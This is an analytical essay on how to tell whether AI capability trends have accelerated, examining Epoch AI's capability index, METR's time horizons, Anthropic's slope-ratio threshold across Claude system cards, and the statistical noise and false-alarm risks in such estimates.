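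Ho and colleagues found a similar result in the earlier paper behind the ECI, with a ratio of 1.95 and a breakpoint also in April 2024. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. Both ratios are below 2, the threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. They also confirmed on simulated data that a search of this kind can find a bend in a straight trend by chance.

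A change in the trend of METR's time horizons is no easier to date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an analysis that repeatedly left out a random 20% of the models and searched for the breakpoint again. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in METR's data and dated it to October 2024.

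These dates raise the question of whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's entire interval for the ECI breakpoint falls before that date, and according to the LessWrong post, several models without built-in reasoning already lie on METR's faster trend. Taken literally, the dates put the start of the acceleration months before reasoning models were available to the public.

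### Whether the bent line is worth having

A bent line never fits worse than a straight one, because it can always set both slopes to the same value. The analyst therefore needs a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Two common ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the fitted curve makes the observed scores. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Epoch AI counts two parameters for the straight line and four for the bent one, which adds a second slope and a breakpoint. With 17 record-setters, the extra parameters add 4 points to the AIC and about 5.7 to the BIC. The bend improved the likelihood term by about 9 points, so the bent line scored better on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on the AIC and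 47.0 against 50.4 on the BIC.

Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable if the trend bent as if it stayed straight. How convincing this is depends on what one believed beforehand. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader objects that BIC is somewhat arbitrary and suggests stating prior odds openly, for example 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line. Multiplying by the Bayes factor would change those odds to about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a bend, and even odds to 5.7 to 1.

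### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

The test on the ECI compared a bent line with a straight line on the same scores used to fit them. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested which of eight curves best predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It ran this test on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2.

The table gives the eight curves, where t is the number of years since the first model in the series and the other letters are parameters to fit.

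| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a searched breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
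| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by the exponent |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

Including the last curve doesn't require believing in infinite capability. It represents the most extreme version of the feedback loop, and it would have been important if this curve had predicted best by a wide margin.

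Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: only the record-setting models, the main named releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that draws a straight line between one record and the next. The fourth removes the effect of release frequency. The daily series contain far more numbers than the release-based ones but no more information, because every value comes from the same few models.

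The comparison used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, used it to predict the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the procedure until no models were left to predict. This resembles real forecasting, where only past data are available. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model alone and for all models in the following three, six, nine and twelve months. It had chosen six months as the main horizon beforehand, so it could not pick the horizon with the most striking result.

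A single unusual model could still change which curve ranked first, so Epoch AI ran a leave-one-out check, removing each model in turn and ranking the curves again. For the daily series, it removed blocks covering a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these runs was counted among the best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this technique as approximate and doesn't claim to calculate the probability that the acceleration is real.

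The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed acceleration under all four ways of preparing the data. Across these three measures, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models began at a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. For WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best.

The reasoning split has an advantage over the other curves because it uses the analyst's knowledge of which models belong on which line. Nobody fitting a trend in early 2024 would have known to start a second line that September. The method is well suited to describing that change, but it could not have predicted it and would not predict the next one.

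Several of the upward-bending curves also performed well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. This matters for a risk judgement because Anthropic's threshold requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The exponential and the reasoning split fit the past about equally well, but only the exponential, in which the pace is still rising, suggests further acceleration. In the reasoning split, the pace rose once and has been constant since.

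### What separate lines reveal about the breakpoint

Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026. The scores of record-setting reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line. The invented series above has nearly the same shape, with a 5-point jump and a doubled pace.

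The jump may explain the puzzling date in April 2024. Epoch AI's earlier method required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump. A joined line can reach the higher level only by starting to climb early. If we extend the reasoning line of September 2026 backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A joined line would therefore produce a breakpoint in roughly the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

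The trend may still have accelerated. Non-reasoning models also improved quickly during 2024, and a real acceleration in the spring would look much the same. There are too few models to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

The reasoning line stayed straight until at least June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This is consistent with a straight line because a company that starts below the frontier can speed up for months without changing the field's record.

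### How general the acceleration is

Epoch AI warns that its headline result may be less general than it sounds, because the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics. Work in these subjects can be checked automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. Developers have also deliberately worked on them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

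WeirdML V2 can't settle that question. It is also a programming benchmark, so it can't tell us about law, management or scientific judgement.

For a threshold on AI research, a bias towards programming is partly appropriate, since researchers spend much of their time writing and running code. They also have to choose which experiments are worth running, and the evidence that AI progress on this skill has accelerated is mixed. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill and expresses the result as both a compute multiplier and a performance multiplier. The compute multiplier had a breakpoint, after which it doubled every few months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier had no statistically significant breakpoint (p = 0.12) and, when fitted with a single trend, doubled about every 15 months (interval 8 to 30 months).

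The faster result held under several changes of method. Leaving out the two newest models gave a doubling time of 3.0 months, and forcing the lines to meet gave 2.5 months. The choice of what to measure mattered far more than either change. Anyone who cited only the first multiplier would report a sharp acceleration in research judgement, but the second shows no clear sign of one.

### How the starting date changes the answer

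An analyst can also look for acceleration without choosing a breakpoint, by fitting one line to the whole series and another to recent models only. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates. It also compares a new suite of 228 tasks with the old suite of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
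| From 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling time falls with each later start, as one would expect if the horizon's growth had accelerated. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the rows in each column would differ only by noise.

The size of that acceleration depends on the comparison. On the new tasks, the pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the pace over the whole series and 1.5 times the pace since 2023. If a company set its threshold at a factor of two, the first comparison would exceed it and the second would not. Both longer periods include the recent models, which raise the average pace. A proper slope ratio would compare the recent models with earlier ones alone, and would probably be larger.

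The table also shows that the measured trend depends on the tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new task suite, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth even though the models had not changed. The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

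Climate researchers have the same problem with much longer series. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) tests whether warming has sped up in five temperature datasets. All five show statistically significant acceleration when the analysis starts in 1955, but only one does when it starts in 1975, and three do when it starts in 1980. Each series has more than 500 monthly values.

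In a series of ten or twenty models, the first one can strongly affect the slope, especially if a long gap follows it. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the time horizons of models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, recalculates its trend with each model left out in turn. Leaving out GPT-3.5 makes the doubling time substantially longer. *Think Fast* calls the result robust because the new interval still contains the original estimate, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the new interval is also much wider.

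GPT-4 has a similar influence on Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year with 6. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points more almost a year later. Without GPT-4, a line fitted to the nine other non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's data rises by about 11 points a year, which reduces the ratio of the slopes from 2.2 to 1.3.

Reasoning models have improved faster whether or not GPT-4 is included, but whether they have improved twice as fast depends on that single model from 2023. Leaving GPT-4 out isn't obviously right, because the trend line then begins just after a year in which the frontier barely moved. Epoch AI's leave-one-out check from April doesn't settle the matter, because it tested which curve predicted best, and that ranking can stay the same while the slope ratio changes a great deal.

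## How Anthropic has used the slope ratio since April 2026

Anthropic's trend depends on fewer models than most public trends do. In February 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6, only eight Claude models counted as record-setters in its analysis. The ninth was Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it became the first model for which Anthropic published a slope ratio. The company reported that its trend had bent upwards but said it did not know whether the faster pace would last. By September, it was still publishing the index but no longer gave a ratio, and it had come to regard Mythos Preview as a one-time jump.

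### The bend at Mythos Preview

For each Claude model, Anthropic used the configuration that scored highest on its index, the AECI, and excluded any model that did not beat all its predecessors. It calculated the slope ratio three times, each time using a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, or a slope ratio of two. The ratio ranges from just below two to above four depending on which of three successive models is chosen, so that choice determines whether the threshold is met.

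A single jump would be enough to produce most of this range. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Suppose that the model at the breakpoint was exactly on that trend, and that the later line runs straight from there to a model 5.8 points above it:

| Months since the breakpoint | Gain on the old trend | Gain including the jump | Slope ratio |
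|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The jump is the same size in every row. A later breakpoint gives a higher ratio only because it spreads the jump over fewer months, so the 4.3 is not evidence of a stronger acceleration than the 1.86. The last row assumes that a later model, a year after the breakpoint, has the same lead over the old trend. The ratio then falls to 1.4.

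Anthropic checked the result in two ways. In the ablation runs, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and refitted the index to see whether a few of them had produced the bend. The newest model may also always look exceptional on the tests of its day, which would make a bend at the end of the series weak evidence of acceleration. To test for this, Anthropic ran a walk-forward analysis, in which it refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, and checked whether that date's new model also seemed to break the trend.

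The company published no ratios from either check. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under ablation, but in the conclusion of the same chapter it writes that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with the changes it made to the data and the method. Both statements can be true if the bend was always there and only its size varied, but a threshold set at a factor of two depends on that size.

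Anthropic describes the slope ratio as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since AI can hardly be speeding up progress if capabilities in general are not improving faster. In April the trend had steepened, so the ratio could not rule this out, and the company had to argue instead that human researchers had produced the gains. Its main reason for judging that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was its own daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing research staff.

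### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.7 followed shortly afterwards. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the Mythos Preview result, quotes the relevant passage of the Opus 4.7 system card. Anthropic had fitted a straight line, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the error bars of the old trend, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

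At 13.6 points a year, these distances put Opus 4.7 about four weeks ahead of the line and Mythos Preview about five months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic had made at least half a year of normal progress in two months. The later figures roughly agree. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, normal progress would have added 2.3 points in the two months after its release. Adding the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the line gives about seven months of normal progress.

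The essay's question is whether this was the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7 is some evidence that it wasn't, since Anthropic's next model was back near the old trend line. The commenter also infers that Mythos Preview probably had not sped up research enough to improve Opus 4.7. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic's staff did not get an early version of Mythos Preview until 24 February, when much of the work on Opus 4.7 may already have been finished.

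Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 155.5, but calculated it from only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. To make the comparison fair, it recalculated the scores for Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3) using the same 11 evaluations.

The recalculation is also a small test of the index. On the 11 evaluations, Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7, compared with slightly under 4.8 points in the earlier card after allowing for Opus 4.7's later date. It is reassuring that far fewer tests gave nearly the same gap, but the smaller set may be part of the larger one and would then share its biases.

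Neither model set a record, so neither entered the calculation. Anthropic stated in the Opus 4.8 card that the slope ratios were the same as in April.

### A higher line instead of a steeper one

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged that it had not crossed the threshold either. It gave two reasons, and repeated both on 1 September for Claude Mythos 5.1. It saw no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to substituting for its research staff. In the September card, Anthropic reported these scores from a single fit of the index:

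| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

Anthropic had also changed the plot. In April it drew three bent lines, one for each breakpoint. In September it drew one straight line, fitted to the record-setting models before Mythos Preview, and showed the newer models above it. Anthropic was now asking how far a model was above the old trend, and whether that distance was growing.

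According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 stood above the trend line by about the same margin as its other recent Mythos-class models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that moved the whole line up without speeding up later progress. The invented series of six models illustrates the same difference between a jump and a change of pace.

Distance from a fixed line is a better test of that difference than the ratio. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in April, its models' margin over the old line would have grown by 5.5 points by 1 September, from 5.8 to more than 11. A steady margin is therefore evidence against a doubling, but much weaker evidence against a moderate acceleration. At one and a half times the old pace, the margin would have grown by less than 3 points, which is easy to miss when the interval around Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide.

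The scores in the table support the same conclusion. Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5, which came out less than three months earlier. The expected gain over that time would be about 3 points at the old pace and about 6 at twice that pace.

METR's estimate that the pace has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is harder to reconcile with a one-time jump. If the scores had jumped by 5.8 points in April and otherwise kept to the old slope, a line fitted from October 2025 to October 2026 would give a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the fitting method. METR's best estimate is higher, which suggests that something besides the jump had changed. But the lower end of its interval is 1.5, so the jump alone might still explain the estimate.

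A steady overall score can also hide faster progress on one kind of task. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR, whose findings Anthropic reprints in the card, considered this consistent with an above-trend increase in particular skills that matter for AI research. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly trained its models on similar tasks, and it found Mythos 5.1 still below expert level on two tests that require more judgement. A feedback loop might begin in a few such skills, and it would at first barely change an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

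### Counting only record-setters

Anthropic has good reason to count only record-setting models, since smaller and cheaper ones would pull the trend down. In the first table, a breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 3.6. If the later line also had to account for Opus 4.7, which is only 1.0 point above the old trend, the ratio would fall to about 2.5. If smaller models counted, a company could hide an acceleration by releasing more of them, intentionally or not, which would make the ratio too easy to weaken as rule-out evidence.

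The rule has a drawback, however, because it treats overestimates and underestimates differently. Suppose Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview were three points too high. The model would still set its record, and later models would count only if they beat the inflated score. The rule would therefore exclude the models that fell short, even though their scores might reveal the error. The rule does nothing to correct the estimate, though refitting the index with harder benchmarks can eventually do so.

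The rule also leaves out some evidence about the company's pace. Although Opus 4.7 was no use for measuring the frontier, it was a good measure of how much Anthropic had improved its models of that class. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it reported the model's distance from the old trend while leaving the model out of the ratio. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes the result to mean that Mythos Preview was above trend because it could use its extra size. If he is right, a series that mixes model sizes will bend upward whenever the company moves to a larger size.

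In July, Anthropic reportedly put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3), its highest estimate for any model up to then, against 161.3 for Mythos 5. It reportedly still treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier point, which left the slope ratio unchanged. In the card's summary, Anthropic described Opus 5 as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, and as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research.

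Leaving Opus 5 out can reasonably be defended. Its lead of 0.8 points is small compared with an interval more than nine points wide, so it might well have been the weaker model. Counting it would give weight to luck, as with GPT-5 Pro in Epoch AI's data, and an analyst would learn almost nothing about the trend.

But the rule Anthropic stated in April counts any model that raises the highest score, by however little, and on these figures Opus 5 did. If the company wants to require a clear lead, it can say how large the lead must be and apply that threshold to every model in the series. Otherwise it decides whether a model counts after seeing its score, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation with confidence.

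By September Anthropic was calling Opus 5 "our previous frontier". It also reported results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model is given a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and must find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 and slightly higher than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspected the lead over Mythos 5.1 was an artefact, because its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful. Still, CoBench is closer to AI research than most benchmarks in the index, and its results give no reason to rank Opus 5 below Mythos 5.

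Leaving out Opus 5 probably did not make the slope ratio too low. If the model was about as far from the old trend as Mythos Preview, including it would have lowered the ratio, as in the last rows of the first table. The objection is that Anthropic made an exception to its rule, and the next exception might make the ratio too low.

Anthropic could address this by publishing more than one series, as Epoch AI did in its comparison of curves. It could show its record-setting models, all its main models and each size class separately. A bend that appeared in all three would be much harder to dismiss than one that depends on Mythos Preview.

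### Every card refits the scale

Scores from different cards can't be combined to show the trend, because Anthropic regularly adds evaluations and models to the data and refits the whole index each time, which changes the scores of older models. If the July figures are right, Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 to 160.73 by September and Mythos 5's fell from 161.3 to 159.46, although neither model had changed.

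Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, but they are larger than the gap between the two models. Mythos 5's score fell by the equivalent of more than six weeks of progress on the old trend. Within the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5, but comparing its September score with Opus 5's July score would make it look slightly behind.

Refitting is still right, even if the new score is inconsistent with April's, because few benchmarks in April were hard enough to set a firm upper bound on Mythos Preview's score. As Anthropic adds harder ones, it can estimate the score more accurately.

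The slope ratio can also change in a refit, because the earlier models' scores determine the slope against which later progress is compared. If a new set of benchmarks spread those scores further apart, the earlier trend would become steeper and the ratio would fall, even without new information about any recent model. To check whether the April bend is still present, an analyst therefore needs the score of every record-setting model from the latest fit.

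In April, Anthropic showed the series only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the values from the image. The text of the September card gives figures for three models, but not for Mythos Preview. Readers therefore can't use those figures to check whether the jump is still 5.8 points, although the whole argument for a one-time event depends on its size. A table of scores for all the record-setting models, with the old slope, would take up half a page of each card and reveal hardly anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

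### Was Mythos Preview above the public trend?

Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index and found it on trend. Epoch AI had not published an official score when he wrote. The estimate seems to contradict Anthropic's 5.8 points, and it matters because the public index is the only one that outsiders can calculate themselves.

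At least part of the disagreement comes from comparing the model with different trends. Todd asks whether Mythos Preview broke away from the faster trend across all developers that Epoch AI dates from early 2024, while Anthropic compares it only with earlier Claude models. If, for example, the trend across all developers had reached 158 by April and the trend for Anthropic's own models had reached 152, a Claude model that scored 158 would be on trend for the field and 6 points above trend for the company. Anthropic would have caught up with its competitors.

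Zvi considers the comparison within Claude models the right one. That is reasonable for Anthropic's threshold, since the policy concerns the company's own pace. The public comparison is also useful, because a company that only reaches the level the field's trend predicts may have adopted methods that others already had, or spent more on a larger model. Either could explain the result without a feedback loop. A model far above both the Claude trend and the field's trend would be more worrying.

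The choice of benchmarks could explain the rest. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the public index, compared with the hundreds in Anthropic's. If Anthropic's index has a larger share of long programming tasks, for example, a model that improved most at those would show a bigger gain on it than on the public index.

Each set has its own weakness. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally, so outsiders had few scores and relied mainly on those the company chose to publish. Several came from nearly saturated public tests, such as SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, so an estimate built on them can easily miss a jump. Anthropic's internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into training data, but the company presumably uses them to track the skills it is trying to improve, so a model can gain more on them than on tests Anthropic does not track.

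Later public scores don't support a general break in the trend, because Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stayed straight until at least June. But that line is already steep, so Claude models could follow the public trend and still be improving much faster than models did in 2023.

Anthropic could separate the two explanations with data it already has, by refitting the index on public benchmarks alone and comparing Mythos Preview with the same eight Claude models. Any excess that remained could not come from its internal tests, but if the excess disappeared, those tests would account for the April bend. The company's ablation runs, which removed whole families of benchmarks, may already show which explanation is right, but it has not published the ratios from them.

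## How much noise the estimates carry

In July 2026, Anthropic estimated Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 on its index, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4. The roughly 4 points on either side equal about three months of progress at 15 points a year, a round figure slightly above Anthropic's old trend. That error hardly matters when comparing models from different years, but it matters a great deal when measuring the pace over a few months, and Anthropic's frontier models have often come out only two or three months apart.

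### Where the errors come from

Even if scores were measured without error, the trend in a short series would be uncertain, because a model can lie above or below it for reasons unrelated to the pace of research. For example, the developer may have made the model larger or trained it for longer. With nine record-setting models, as Anthropic had in April, two or three such models can determine the slope.

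The newest model's score also tends to be the least certain. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the IRT formula converts a rise from 50% to 51% into 0.04 units of capability, a rise from 95% to 96% into 0.23, and a rise from 98% to 99% into 0.70. A few mislabelled questions on a nearly saturated test could therefore make a large difference to the capability estimate, so the test reveals little about how good the model is. Anthropic attributed the wide interval around Claude Mythos Preview to a shortage of hard benchmarks. That shortage probably also explains why the interval around Mythos 5.1 in September was lopsided, extending 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above. The tests showed that the model was at least very good but set only a loose upper limit on its capability.

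A few tasks can change a result considerably. In March, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the gain is probably real. If so, both horizons are defensible, and the difference between them depends on how many tasks of this kind METR happened to include.

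Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. One test in Anthropic's April card asks a model to speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster in the standard harness, so an analyst who compared that result with the older Opus 4.6's result in the experimental harness would have seen a decline.

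METR had a milder version of this problem when it changed its evaluation software in January. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR attributes part of such differences to chance. Of the five models it compared, only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores, and both did better with the old software.

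Evaluators also limit how long a model may work and how many tokens (pieces of text) it may use. External testers who tested Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks found that its performance was still improving at the token limit, and regarded their results as a lower bound. If the next model gets more time or tokens, some of its higher score will come from that increase.

Evaluators also sometimes revise old results. Anthropic found a bug that had limited Opus 4.6 to a fifth of the text it could normally take in, and had to repeat its tests. METR's January revision raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes. But the interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, because the new suite had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

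### What refitting on 80% of the benchmarks measures

Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores. It measures how much a model's score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks go into the fit. With only 100 refits, the two or three most extreme results on each side determine its endpoints.

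The interval doesn't account for a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as an emphasis on coding. Every refit also uses the same recorded scores, harness, token budgets and IRT curve, so errors in those hardly affect the interval's width. The interval also excludes real variation between models, since a perfectly measured model can still lie two points off the trend.

The refits probably also understate the uncertainty they do measure, because two random subsamples of this size share most of their benchmarks. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple average of N independent values, each with variance σ²:

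Variance with a fresh set of N values = σ² / N

Variance between 80% subsamples = σ² / (0.8N) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 × σ² / N

A quarter of the variance means half the standard error. An IRT score should behave similarly to a simple average if no single benchmark dominates. Statisticians correct for the overlap with the delete-d jackknife, which doubles the standard error here. Anthropic describes its error bars as plain percentiles of the refits, which suggests that it made no such correction. If so, a fresh set of comparable benchmarks could easily move Mythos 5's score by 8 points instead of 4.

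METR doesn't need this correction because it uses a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original one and allows repeats. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. The 228 tasks belong to only about 80 families, and repeated attempts at a task add less information than one might expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would improve the estimate only for the tasks with mixed results.

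### The standard error of a slope

Suppose two models have scores y₁ and y₂ and came out Δt years apart. The slope between them is (y₂ − y₁) / Δt. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, so

SE(slope) = √(s₁² + s₂²) / Δt

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the scores. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points, which gives a standard error of about 2.1. For two models with this error, released two months apart,

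SE(slope) = √(2.1² + 2.1²) / (2/12) = 2.97 / 0.167 ≈ 18 points a year

The historical slope is about 15 points a year. If two such models gave a measured slope of exactly 15, the 95% interval would run from about −20 to 50, which includes both no progress and triple the historical pace.

Time between the models helps a lot. The standard error falls to about 6 points a year if they are six months apart and to 3 if they are a year apart. Additional models within the same period help surprisingly little. For any number of models with equal errors s, the formula becomes

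SE(slope) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. A third model released exactly halfway between the other two has a release date equal to the average, so it adds nothing to the sum and leaves the standard error unchanged. Even five evenly spaced models reduce it by only 11% compared with the first and last alone.

### How long a doubling can go unnoticed

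The detection delay is the time between a real change in trend and when the data can show it. Suppose a company's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year just as it releases a model, and it releases another T years later. On average, the slope between the two models will be 15 points a year above the old slope, with a standard error of 2.97 / T.

A two-sided 5% test reports a change if the measured slope differs from the old one by more than 1.96 standard errors. The test has an even chance of detecting the doubling when the expected difference equals that limit:

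15 = 1.96 × 2.97 / T, so T = 0.39 years, or 4.7 months

For an 80% chance, the expected difference has to exceed the limit by another 0.84 standard errors:

T = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.97 / 15 = 0.55 years, or 6.7 months

In 6.7 months at the doubled pace, the company would have made more than a year's worth of normal progress. A smaller acceleration takes much longer to detect:

| New pace, points a year | Slope ratio | Months for an even chance | Months for an 80% chance |
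|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 45 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

These figures depend on three assumptions, none of which is quite right: that the errors are independent, that the old slope is known exactly, and that a perfectly measured model would lie exactly on the trend.

Shared benchmarks make detection faster. If a collection of benchmarks happens to suit Claude models, it raises the scores of both models being compared, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the error. Anthropic's revisions suggest this happens. Between July and September, the scores of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 both fell by more than a point, but the gap between them changed by less than half a point.

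Scatter around the trend delays detection of a change in slope because it adds a second source of error to each score. Uncertainty about the old slope also lengthens the delay, but only slightly if the earlier series is long.

| Change to the assumptions | Months for an even chance | Months for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
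| Models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Both of these | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| The old slope has a standard error of 2 points a year | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Each score's standard error is 4.2 instead of 2.1 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

The correlation and the scatter are illustrative because Anthropic has published neither. The jackknife correction, shown in the last row, has a larger effect than any other change in the table. Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the interval for the difference between two models, which it can calculate from the refits it already runs.

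Anthropic's newer method, which measures how far a model lies above the old trend line, detects a doubling sooner. If the line is known exactly, only the newest score adds error, and the delay for an even chance of detection falls to 1.96 × 2.1 / 15 = 0.27 years, or 3.3 months. But an analyst can't tell a jump from a faster trend using one model's score, and still has to wait for later models.

### Why searching for a bend raises false alarms

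The 5% error rate applies to one test that the analyst chose before seeing the data. Anthropic calculated its slope ratio at three breakpoints. If each had a 5% chance of showing a bend in a straight trend, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 14%. The real figure is lower, because all three tests use the same newest model and tend to give the same result. Epoch AI's search over 5,000 dates has the same problem on a larger scale. Its BIC calculation counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty for a date selected for its good fit.

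Testing a trend because the latest model looks unusual is a less obvious way of searching for a positive result. If nobody would have calculated a slope ratio for an ordinary model, every earlier release was also an opportunity for a false alarm. With nine independent releases and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the probability of at least one is 37%.

Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old line. If its standard error was 2.1 points and the line was exact, that is 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of nine releases would fall that far from the line is about 5%, so the result is much weaker evidence, though still suggestive. The real standard error was probably larger, since Anthropic describes the model's error bars as quite large.

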